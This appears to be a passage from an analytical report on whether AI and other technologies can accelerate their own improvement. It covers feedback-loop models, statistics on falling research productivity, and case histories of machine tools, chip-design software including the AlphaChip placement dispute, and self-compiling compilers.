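A similar problem arises within the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI helps to improve. Suppose both are necessary and each uses half the computation. If the algorithm that AI helps to improve becomes ten times as efficient, total computation falls to 55 percent of its original level. That algorithm then uses only about 9 percent of the total, so improving it further achieves little. Even if it used no computation at all, the system would be only twice as efficient as it was originally.

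They call the result a "growth spurt". The condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds for a time and then fails, unless AI starts to improve the other algorithm as well. A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If the programs that do the basic arithmetic on a chip already reach half of its theoretical speed, they can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems like this, where a computer can test an answer cheaply, and less with designing new kinds of model, where a proper test may require an expensive training run.

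Scarce inputs can also weaken the loop. More AI researchers need more computers for their experiments, and high-quality training data could run short. Training compute may limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. In an extreme version, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, capability equals T × A until A reaches T, and T × T after that. If T stayed at 100, capability would rise with A until it reached 10,000 and then stop rising.

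But growing compute may be the reason researchers found methods that work at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do. Past progress therefore can't show whether an AI with fixed compute would stop improving.

Burtsev models exhaustion with a fixed frontier, a level of capability that current methods can approach but never reach, so research gets harder near it. In his simulations, reaching 80 percent of the frontier takes 96 years without feedback and 74 years with feedback too weak ever to amplify itself. When feedback temporarily exceeds the threshold for amplifying itself, it takes 25 years, and in his strongest case about 5. He chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the durations have no value as forecasts, but in the simulations a temporary acceleration can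 bring a lasting lead. A scientific breakthrough that moved the frontier could also restart acceleration after it had ended.

### Acceleration in narrow skills only

The loop depends only on the skills that help improve AI. An AI could become much better at speeding up training code without becoming much better at running a hospital, particularly if learning to run a hospital requires data that are hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which determine AI's effect on the economy.

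Broad skills accelerate only if the feedback is strong enough to offset any weakening of the link between better algorithms and broad skills. For example, if the loops through narrow skills add up to 1.1, algorithmic efficiency accelerates. But if each 1 percent rise in efficiency also weakens the link by 0.2 percent, the total for broad skills is 0.9, and their growth slows.

This separation may not last. An AI that is good only at optimising other AI systems might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything. Progress in easily tested work such as programming and mathematics would also have some economic effect. Still, a sharp acceleration in AI research would not by itself be evidence of a similar acceleration in medicine or manufacturing.

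### Revenue and investment

Besides doing research itself, the technology can earn money to buy more research effort. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, explains why this could matter for the whole economy. In standard models of growth through research, doubling the stock of ideas together with all other inputs more than doubles output. Higher output can buy more of the other inputs, but so far it hasn't been able to simply buy more people. If AI could replace human labour, an economy could turn output into more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas. In these models, growth then generally becomes explosive.

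The same loop can operate within a single company, where better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers and data to improve the AI further. With β = 0.8, the technological feedback alone was too weak. To add investment, Cunningham and colleagues first divide the strength of the capability loop by β, which gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 2 percent, and each percent of capability raises revenue by 0.15 percent, the investment loop adds 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. The total is 1.05, just above the threshold, even without counting the extra compute for experiments.

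Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the technological ones. Companies can install better software in a day, while a data centre takes much longer to build. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for equipment before the revenue arrives, and they already finance most of the spending at AI laboratories. But they could withdraw the money if their expectations changed, even if the AI kept improving.

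Burtsev's basic model treats spending as something decided outside the loop, such as a government grant of fixed size. Extra spending then makes development faster but doesn't affect whether gains amplify themselves. If a company's budget grows because its AI has improved, the spending becomes part of the feedback and can push it over the threshold. Burtsev's result therefore conflicts with the earlier one only if it is applied to spending funded by the AI's own improvement.

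### Loops between industries and laboratories

Technologies can also improve each other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of chips and chip-design tools. Davidson and colleagues build a general model in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, while rising output funds more research in every sector. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

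Two technologies, say software and chips, can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose each one's own loop adds up to 0.8, and a 1 percent improvement in either also speeds up improvement in the other by 0.3 percent. The total is then 1.1 when they advance together, so both accelerate. The effect has to run in both directions. If chips sped up progress in software but software did nothing for chips, progress in chips would slow down, and eventually so would progress in software.

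This is why small amounts of automation outside AI can matter. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The objection to infinite growth from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also applies here, so the result is better read as a sign of strong feedback than as a forecast of when this will happen.

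Burtsev finds the same effect among laboratories that learn from one another. In one of his scenarios, three laboratories share improvements freely, but none has enough feedback to accelerate alone. In another, three closed laboratories share little, and one is exactly at the threshold for accelerating alone. The open group has 20 percent less research effort and a longer delay, but its leading laboratory gets from 50 to 80 percent of the frontier in 2.8 years, while the closed group's leader takes 6.1 years. Burtsev assumes the strength of the sharing, but such sharing would make acceleration harder to measure, because someone who studied each open laboratory separately would find all three below the threshold and miss the group's acceleration.

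## Statistical records: complexity, research effort and rates of progress

The blind-search model predicts that technologies whose parts interact more will improve more slowly. Testing this requires a measure of interaction that works for batteries, aircraft and medical scanners. A design structure matrix would be the obvious choice, but drawing one up means interviewing many of a product's engineers. Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee of MIT could find a matrix for only one technology with a known rate of improvement, so they used patents instead.

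### Interactions counted in patents

Patent applicants usually explain what was wrong with earlier designs. One patent on capacitors, which store electric charge, describes how liquid leaking from the capacitor can damage nearby components and stop the device from working. For *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and an intern read 60 patents from five technologies and marked passages like this one, in which parts interfere with one another or one function impairs another. They noted 30 words that tended to appear in such passages and narrowed the list to six that were common in every field and usually signalled an interaction: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They then counted how often these six words appeared per 100,000 words of text in the 100 most-cited patents of each of 27 technologies.

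The performance of these technologies improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. Basnet and Magee compared these rates with the inverse of the word count and found a correlation of +0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect straight line. Because they used the inverse, a positive correlation means that technologies with more interaction words improved more slowly, as the model predicts. If there were no relationship, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

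The correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in rates (0.56 squared). Some of the rest may come from the other factor in Basnet and Magee's model, how strongly performance responds when a designer changes a dimension. They cite a finding that doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40 percent, and such changes improve some technologies far more than others. The patent study didn't measure this factor. Basnet and Magee drew 20 random groups of 14 technologies to check whether a few unusual ones were producing the result, and the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81. Because the groups overlap heavily, this is much weaker evidence than 20 independent confirmations would be.

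A bigger worry is whether counting six words can measure interactions at all. In the patents that the two readers checked, "overcome" signalled an interaction 98 percent of the time, but "fail" only 72 percent. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, which is plausible. CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest, although Basnet and Magee give the MRI machine and the jet engine as examples of complex products. They also had to drop genome sequencing, because its patents are full of chemical formulas that distort the count.

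Patent law doesn't require anyone to describe interactions, and lawyers in different fields may write differently. A patent also covers only one invention, so its wording can't be used to tell how the parts of a whole aircraft affect one another or which part slows the rest. This is a serious gap because in McNerney and colleagues' model, the long-run rate of improvement depends on the slowest part, not the average. The measure is crude, but the correlation is still moderate evidence that complex technologies improve more slowly than simple ones.

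The same records offer little support for the claim that a single technology slows down as it becomes more complex. Performance in all 27 technologies rose roughly exponentially between 1976 and 2013. An exponential curve fitted to four decades of data could hide a mild slowdown, but not a severe one. Basnet and Magee pooled each technology's patents into a single count, so they can't show whether interactions increased over those decades. Rates of improvement also don't measure how much effort it took to sustain them.

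### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing what an industry spends on research by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. At a wage of $100,000, a laboratory's purchase of a $2 million machine counts as 20 researchers. The method also partly accounts for declining talent, because if an industry has to hire less able people as it expands, and pays them less, they count for less.

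For chips, the 2017 working-paper version of their study adds up the research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. This total rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of 35 percent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the larger research effort would have doubled chip density about every 40 days.

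The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. Firms such as Samsung and Texas Instruments make many things besides processors, so Bloom and colleagues used the firms' patents to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors. The narrowest count gives an 8-fold fall in research productivity, and the broadest gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this figure means little because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, and its laboratories grew partly because it took over work that other companies had been doing.

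The calculation also ignores duplicated work, because it assumes that twice the effort produces twice the progress (λ = 1 in the Jones equation). If λ were 0.75, an 18-fold rise in spending would be only about a ninefold rise in useful effort, and research productivity would have fallen by the same factor. None of these adjustments comes close to removing the decline.

### Crops, medicine and companies

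Chips could be a special case, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for other products. The table shows their main results. Its crop figures count only research on better seeds, and its disease figures use the number of published clinical trials to measure research effort.

| What improved | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
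| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Survival of breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Progress slowed where research productivity fell by more than effort rose. The annual growth of corn yields, for example, dropped by more than half. Cotton yields, by contrast, were growing almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

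The crop results depend heavily on what counts as research on yields. Including research on pesticides and weedkillers shrinks the fall in research productivity from 52-fold to 12-fold for corn, and from 12-fold to 4-fold for wheat. For cotton, research productivity rises by about 1.3 percent a year. The broader definition seems at least as reasonable, since protecting crops from insects also increases the harvest. Seven of the eight crop estimates still show a decline, but its size is much less certain than the narrow figures suggest.

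Equitable Growth objected to measuring progress in percentages, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their study. For new drugs, however, they count the number approved each year, not the growth in that number. Research productivity still fell 11-fold by 2007, before a run of approvals reduced the overall fall to fivefold by 2014, so measuring in percentages does not explain the decline in this field.

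Counting approvals gives equal weight to a drug that saves thousands of lives and one that barely improves on its predecessor. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimate the years of life saved for cancer and heart disease. They multiply a disease's share of deaths by the years of life a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

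The size of the decline depends on the starting date, because research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s. It also depends on how effort is measured. If effort is measured by all publications on cancer instead of clinical trials alone, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 over the whole period. Publications are a poor measure of effort, though, because scientists who split the same results into more papers would appear to be doing more research.

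Bloom and colleagues also looked at companies listed on US stock exchanges, to see whether the products they had chosen were typical. They used sales growth as one measure of progress. Among the 469 firms they could follow over three decades, research effort rose about fourfold and research productivity fell ninefold. Productivity rose at only 12 percent of the firms. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because percentage growth in sales tends to fall as firms get larger, even if their laboratories are as good as ever.

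For the US economy, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Economy-wide figures can mislead because a growing economy makes more kinds of products. If researchers spread out over more of them, the number working on each might not change. The studies of chips and crops avoid this problem by following one product at a time. According to a review by Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund used the same method and extended the finding beyond the United States.

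### How fast each field gets harder

Research productivity can fall sharply in a field that has become harder only slowly relative to its progress. Over 43 years, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold, but chip density rose about three-million-fold. The exponent β in the Jones equation reflects both changes. When growth is steady and λ is 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology.

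Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips, their lowest estimate apart from cotton under the broad definition. Each doubling of chip density raised the research effort needed to keep up the pace by about 15 percent. Their estimate for the whole economy is 3.4, which means that each doubling of productivity would raise the effort needed more than tenfold. For corn, it is between 4.5 and 7.2. Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but they are one of the fields where difficulty has risen least for a given amount of progress, and research effort grew so much because density doubled so many times.

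Comparisons of β between fields depend on the unit of progress. Density is the number of transistors in a given area. If engineers measured the width of a transistor instead, the same progress would give half the growth rate, and β would be 0.4. That is still far below the figures for corn or the whole economy, so the ranking would probably stay the same.

In the blind-search model, β equals γd and d is at least 1, so a β of 0.2 for chips means that γ is at most 0.2, far below the value of 1 in the earlier examples.

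### Patents as a measure of ideas

All these estimates infer the supply of ideas from changes in yields, sales or productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that this treats ideas and growth as the same thing. Good ideas might be as plentiful as ever while regulation, weak competition or something else keeps them from raising output. Fort and colleagues therefore study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth.

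The study uses patents to measure ideas and matches them to nearly all private US employers from 1977 to 2021. Its data reproduce the pattern that started the debate: research spending rose about threefold, with no matching rise in the growth of sales per worker. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. This ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, which may explain why earlier studies of such companies found a decline. Many of the newer companies producing inventions are small or outside manufacturing, and stock-market data tend to miss them.

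Fort and colleagues also measure how patenting changes when a given firm raises its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase was associated with more than 4.5 percent more. These are correlations, and a firm may spend more because it already has a promising idea. But this could explain the trend only if such ideas had become more important over time, which would not suggest that ideas are running out.

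Their remaining test of research is less favourable to them than their summary implies. They ask whether the average firm obtained fewer patents over time, after allowing for changes in what it put into research. They ran 18 versions of this test, with different measures of patents and research, and found a clear decline in only two. But one of those two uses the most familiar pairing, granted patents and research spending, and in that version patents grew much more slowly than expected from the firms' spending.

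The two groups also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they define research productivity differently. Suppose 100 researchers add 50 ideas a year to a stock of 1,000, and later 300 researchers add 225 ideas a year to a stock of 4,500. The stock grows by 5 percent a year in both cases. Fort and colleagues would report that research productivity had risen by half, because each researcher now produces 0.75 ideas a year instead of 0.5. Bloom and colleagues would report that it had fallen by two thirds, because the same percentage growth now takes three times as many researchers.

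For questions about acceleration, the percentage matters most, but the patent evidence is still useful because it limits how large β can be. If ideas per researcher rise as the stock of ideas grows, β must be below 1 (again with λ = 1). It is about 0.7 in this example, far below the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the economy. Either patents are a poor measure of ideas, or much of the apparent rise in difficulty is in turning ideas into growth.

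Companies keep many inventions secret, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these unpatented ideas might be the ones getting harder to find. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, so some of the increase in patents per dollar of research spending could come from a shift towards fields where patents are cheap to obtain. To account for a possible decline in patent quality, Fort and colleagues also count citations by other firms and breakthrough patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Both measures rose relative to spending over the whole period, though breakthrough patents surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back.

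In the second step, from ideas to growth, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link didn't weaken. But growth unrelated to a firm's own patents declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas. If so, research has lost some of its value to the economy, even though each firm's own research works as well as before.

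*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) describes a study of US census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The study found that research spending had a growing effect on productivity, but that its results also became obsolete much faster. A firm in this position has to keep doing research to stay ahead of its rivals. For example, if new research adds 6 percent a year to the value of what a firm knows and obsolescence removes 2 percent, the firm gains 4 percent. If research later adds 9 percent and obsolescence removes 7, the firm gains only 2 percent, even though its research has become more effective. An essay in Asterisk suggests another possibility, that ideas have become harder to sell but not harder to find.

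In *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, Shkliarevsky (2022) recounts Alexey Guzey's case against any attempt to measure a trend in research productivity. Guzey argues that total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, doesn't measure innovation, and that a few selected industries can't represent research as a whole. He concludes that nobody knows whether research productivity is falling. His objection to total factor productivity is a good reason to distrust the 41-fold figure for the US economy, but it doesn't apply to chips, where progress is measured by counting transistors.

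Shkliarevsky proposes judging the growth of knowledge by broad signs, such as changes in people's view of the world, economic growth, population and the use of natural resources. He also finds a decline by these signs, partly because a human-centred view of the world has prevailed for centuries. He offers no data series showing when the decline began or how fast it is, so his approach can't settle a dispute about rates.

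### Complexity and its rivals as explanations

Even where research productivity has clearly fallen, complexity is only one possible cause. The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another, the "burden of knowledge", in a 2009 paper. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, so they train for longer or specialise and work in larger teams. Bloom and colleagues cite the paper's evidence that inventors were older at their first patent and that research teams had grown.

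Longer training alone could not produce declines as large as the seventeen eighteenths that Bloom and colleagues report. Five more years of training would take up only an eighth of a 40-year career. Larger teams could matter more, because output per person falls by three quarters if an invention that once took one person now takes four specialists. However, Fort and colleagues note that Jones used a model to connect age and team size to economic growth and did not show the connection in data.

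The burden of knowledge is easy to confuse with design complexity because both call for larger teams, though for different reasons. A chemist may need ten years to learn a field in which every experiment is simple. Better teaching or a good reference tool would help. An engineer may understand a gearbox perfectly and still have to consult five colleagues before changing it. The engineer needs a more modular gearbox or a program that predicts how a change will affect the other parts.

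Depletion, in which researchers take the easy ideas first, is a simpler explanation. It predicts that productivity falls within a field and recovers when a new field opens, and several of the records fit this pattern. Research productivity for cancer rose for a decade before it fell. Fort and colleagues compare the rise and fall of breakthrough patents around the personal computer to the theory of Evenson and Kislev, in which basic research creates new opportunities and applied research then exhausts them. They also cite a 2025 study of the drug industry by Teng, which found that chemists were discovering new molecular building blocks more slowly, but that new drugs combining known blocks made up for the slowdown.

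Corn helps separate depletion from complexity. Its β is far higher than that of processors, even though corn plants haven't gained parts since 1969 as processors have. Breeders do face interactions, because a gene that raises yield may weaken the stalk, but there is no obvious reason for these to have multiplied. Limits on how much grain a plant can produce from the sunlight it receives seem a more natural explanation for the high β.

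Regulation can raise the cost of research without making ideas harder to find. If an agency demands larger trials before it approves a drug, approvals per dollar fall even if promising molecules are as easy to find as before. This could account for part of the decline in drug research productivity. It is a poor general explanation, because research productivity has also fallen in chipmaking, where denser chips don't need an agency's approval.

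Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may now be spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position, and such research adds little to progress even when it succeeds. Total research could also become less productive if more of the money went to firms that use it badly, even if no problem became harder.

These causes can operate together, and the records don't separate them. Isolating the effect of complexity would require the test McNerney and colleagues suggested, which tracks interactions through successive versions of one product. The patent study compares different technologies, and Bloom and colleagues follow effort over time without measuring interactions. Complexity may well have contributed to the decline in chips. The correlation across 27 technologies makes that somewhat more likely but doesn't show how much complexity contributed.

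### Difficulty and better tools, measured together

Steady progress in chips required steadily growing research effort, and the same is broadly true of soybeans and new drugs. But Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort leaves out most of what a technology contributes to its own improvement. They convert spending on equipment into an equivalent number of researchers, so a computer counts the same as one that cost as much ten years earlier, even if it runs a thousand times as many simulations. Any benefit from its speed appears as higher research productivity. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold even with the help of better computers and design software.

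The Jones equation shows how much this could hide. Let s again be the percentage by which research effort rises when the technology itself improves by 1 percent, and keep λ at 1. If density grows steadily by 35 percent a year while measured effort grows by 6.8 percent, then

β − s = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

The estimate of 0.2 is therefore the rise in difficulty minus the help from the technology, so it equals β only if that help was zero. The table shows three combinations that fit the record for chips equally well. Its last column gives the rise in effort that the same progress would have required if the tools had never improved.

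| Help from better chips (s) | True rise in difficulty (β) | Effort needed without better tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 18-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | about 750-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | about 31,000-fold |

Even perfectly accurate figures for total spending and transistor counts can't distinguish the case in the first row, where better chips contributed nothing to the design of later ones, from the case in the last, where progress would have been almost impossible without them.

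They do show that the help chips gave to research fell short of the rising difficulty. If s had exceeded β, density would have grown faster and faster even with a fixed research effort, and with the 18-fold increase in effort it would have accelerated sharply. Instead it grew at a steady rate, so using chips as research tools didn't produce self-sustaining acceleration.

The research effort may have grown partly because chips improved. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that it was worthwhile for companies to keep expanding their research despite its falling productivity. In that case, the technology supported its own progress both by improving the tools and by bringing in money for more researchers. The records show the extra researchers, but identifying the tools' contribution requires evidence on how designers worked with and without them.

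## Case histories: machine tools, chip design and software tools

Industrial history can at least show who or what did the work of improving a technology, although spending and output figures can't separate the effects of rising difficulty from those of better tools. The questions in each case are which part of that work the technology did, whether its advance then sped up, held steady or slowed, and what was left for people. The answers are quite different for machine tools, chip-design software and compilers.

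### Machine tools

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. To cut a screw, the tool must also travel along the metal at a steady rate, which is very hard to maintain by hand. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which an existing screw, called the lead screw, moved the tool. Gears linked the lead screw to the spinning metal, so changing the gears gave a finer or coarser thread from the same lead screw.

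Such a lathe can cut lead screws for more lathes, but copying alone doesn't make them more accurate. If the lead screw is slightly wrong at some point along its length, the copy will be too, and the cutting adds more errors. Toolmakers made better screws by correcting these errors. A long nut grips many turns of the thread and averages out their faults, and a maker who has measured a remaining error can add a guide that shifts the tool to cancel it. The corrected screw then goes into the next lathe. It can also measure small distances, since a hundredth of a turn moves it forward by a hundredth of the distance between threads.

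Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, helped to spread a similar method for making flat surfaces. Two metal plates can fit each other perfectly when one is slightly hollow and the other slightly domed, but if three plates all fit one another, they must all be flat. A worker who keeps comparing the plates in pairs and scraping off the high spots can therefore make three flat plates without having a flat one to start with.

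The machines did the cutting and helped with the measuring, while people found the errors and worked out how to cancel them. How the pace of improvement changed is harder to determine. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, explains that economic historians often count patents across a whole industry, while business historians use the records of single firms. Patent counts can rise without lathes becoming more accurate, and one firm may not be typical.

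Much of the improvement also came through other industries. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, attributed this to "technological convergence". Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles sold different goods, but all had to cut metal to precise shapes, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one could sell the solution to the others. For example, Brown & Sharpe developed the universal milling machine in the 1860s to cut the spiral grooves of drills used in making muskets, and other metalworking trades then adopted it.

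Bresnahan's *Technological change in ICT* (2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing and emphasizes the shared knowledge that builds up among competing suppliers. This is a historical example of the loops between industries that the theory describes. Much of it would be missed by studying only how lathes are used to make other lathes.

### Chip design: from drawings to code

Engineers laid out the first microprocessors by hand. Intel's 4004, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and technicians cut its pattern into large sheets of film and shrank it photographically. Over the next two decades, software took over one step after another. Placement programs position the components, and routing programs draw the wires between them. With synthesis, an engineer writes code that describes what a circuit should do, and a program turns that code into logic gates.

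All these programs run on computers built from earlier chips. The programs made designers far more productive, but the number of transistors per chip grew even faster. In 1997 SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, warned that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 percent a year and design capability by only about 20 percent, according to Foster's *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013). NISTEP, a Japanese institute for science policy, put the growth in transistors per chip at 58 percent a year and the growth in design productivity per engineer at 21 percent.

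The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), the industry's shared forecast, described 42 percent growth in design productivity per generation of chips as insufficient. It calculated that productivity would have to double with each generation to preserve designers' freedom. The table makes the three sets of figures comparable by assuming that the number of transistors doubles with each generation in the roadmap. The last column also assumes that engineers design the whole chip from scratch.

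| Figures | Growth in transistors | Growth in design productivity | Productivity gain per 1 percent more transistors | Design work for a chip with 100 times the transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH warning, 1997 | 40 percent a year | 20 percent a year | 0.54 percent | 8-fold |
| Japanese estimate | 58 percent a year | 21 percent a year | 0.42 percent | 15-fold |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 100 percent per generation | 42 percent per generation | 0.51 percent | 10-fold |

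The growth rates differ widely, but in each case productivity rose by roughly half a percent for every 1 percent more transistors. It would have had to rise by 1 percent to keep the design work per chip constant, so design tools slowed the growth of that work but did not stop it.

The half percent combines the effect of better chips on chip design with other effects. It includes gains from better software and working methods, and it is net of any losses from growing complexity. It also covers the engineers who arrange transistors on a chip, while the work of making transistors smaller is done mostly by other engineers.

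### How the industry lived with the gap

Foster argues that the industry never felt the effects of the gap. One reason is that engineers reuse ready-made design blocks. SemiWiki, a trade site, notes that the roadmap's experts already recognised the growing role of these blocks. This modular approach reduces design work. If engineers copy three quarters of a chip from existing blocks, they have to design only a quarter from scratch, although they still have to make the blocks work together.

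The 2001 roadmap projected how a chip's area would divide between new logic, reused logic and memory if design productivity grew too slowly. Memory adds transistors with little extra design work because it consists of the same small circuit repeated many times. Growth in the number of transistors therefore overstates how much harder chips became to design.

Companies also hired many more engineers, and they didn't always use all the density that manufacturing offered. From about 2007, transistor density in finished products rose 1.6-fold per generation, although manufacturing still allowed the usual doubling. The gap between design and manufacturing may have contributed to this shortfall, but it is only one possible cause.

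People still had to decide what a chip should do, divide it into blocks and check that the finished design worked. Engineers call this checking functional verification. Foster, drawing on a survey of verification, explains that it gets harder as parts interact, because two blocks that each work alone can fail together.

### The dispute over Google's chip placement

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, in under six hours. They described the results as better than or comparable to engineers' layouts in power use, performance and area. Google, which later named the system AlphaChip, also applied the method to its own AI chips, so the work is a direct example of AI helping to design the hardware it runs on.

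AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. It places the blocks one at a time on a grid. After that, another routine arranges clusters of smaller components around them, and a formula scores the layout by estimated wire length, density and congestion. The program relies on this rough score because completing the design after every attempt would be far too slow.

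In a 2022 internal study, Google researchers claimed that simulated annealing, a much older method, did better than reinforcement learning. Annealing moves blocks at random and keeps the changes that improve the score. Early on it also accepts some that make the score worse, which helps it escape layouts that no small change can improve. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) retested the reinforcement learning method in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, after Google's researchers criticised an earlier study by the group.

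The critics mainly objected that the earlier study had skipped pre-training on other chips, used too little computing power, perhaps stopped training too early and tested outdated manufacturing technologies. In the retest, Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. They used about ten times as many data-collection processes as before, but still only half as many as Google. They argue, citing Google's documentation, that this difference affects speed but not quality.

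They then completed each design with the same commercial software and measured the result. The table shows one of the larger test designs, a four-core processor in an older 45-nanometre technology. In the figures for computing time, one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones.

| Method | Wire length (metres) | Power (watts) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4.57 | 21,507 processor-hours |
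| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4.51 | 896 processor-hours |
| Commercial placement program | 23.1 | 4.43 | 2.6 processor-hours |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4.47 | under 12 hours |

AlphaChip did poorly overall in this comparison. Across nine combinations of chip design and technology, annealing gave shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and a better score in six, but AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in most of them. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases.

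The rough score may be part of the problem, because a program that gets better at it doesn't necessarily get better at designing chips. Cheng and colleagues took 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for one design and compared their scores with the finished results. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total timing violations.

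The retest doesn't settle the matter. Cheng and colleagues were defending their own earlier study, and they left out a newer version of Google's code that combines reinforcement learning with an established placement program. They also couldn't test Google's private chip designs, on which the system might do better. Google says it used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips. This is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but it doesn't show another method would have done worse on the same blocks.

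According to Cheng and colleagues, the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still not fully available as of November 2025. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with first treating placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but argues that it would be better to learn the score itself from experts' layouts. For now, the claim that AlphaChip outperforms experts lacks independent confirmation, and the best public tests are evidence against it.

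An expert took less than a day on these test designs, and the commercial program took two hours at most. Even a clear win would therefore have saved little labour, so the benefit would have to come from better chips.

### Compilers that compile themselves

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that each version can compile the next. Suppose they add an optimisation that makes compiled programs run 5 percent faster. They first compile the new compiler's code with the old compiler. The result produces faster programs but isn't faster itself, because the old compiler compiled it. They then compile the same code with the new compiler, and the resulting compiler also runs about 5 percent faster. A third round brings no further speedup because its output is identical to the second's, and developers compare the two to check for errors.

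A compiler can thus literally improve itself, but only for one round, because it applies the optimisations people have written and doesn't find new ones. The extra speed also does little to help people find them. If developers spend a tenth of their day waiting for the compiler, making it 5 percent faster frees about half a percent of their time.

Compiler optimisation has also improved slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, in imitation of Moore's Law, that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He assumed that 36 years of research had produced optimisations that made programs about four times as fast, a gain of about 4 percent a year.

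In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) tested this by comparing the speed of standard programs with optimisation on and off. With optimisation, eight general programs ran 3.3 times as fast on average, and nine scientific programs ran 8.1 times as fast. These gains come to just under 3 percent a year for the general programs and about 5 percent for the scientific ones over the 45 years since 1955. Scott put the gain from hardware at 60 percent a year.

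One of Scott's eight general programs was a compiler, gcc. Optimisation made it 2.8 times as fast, a gain of a little over 2 percent a year. So even if every hour of compiler research had depended on the speed of compilers, the feedback would have been weak.

Scott's method probably understates the gains somewhat, because a modern compiler uses some clever techniques even with optimisation switched off. The method also gives only an average over the whole period, so it would not reveal even a sharp slowdown in progress.

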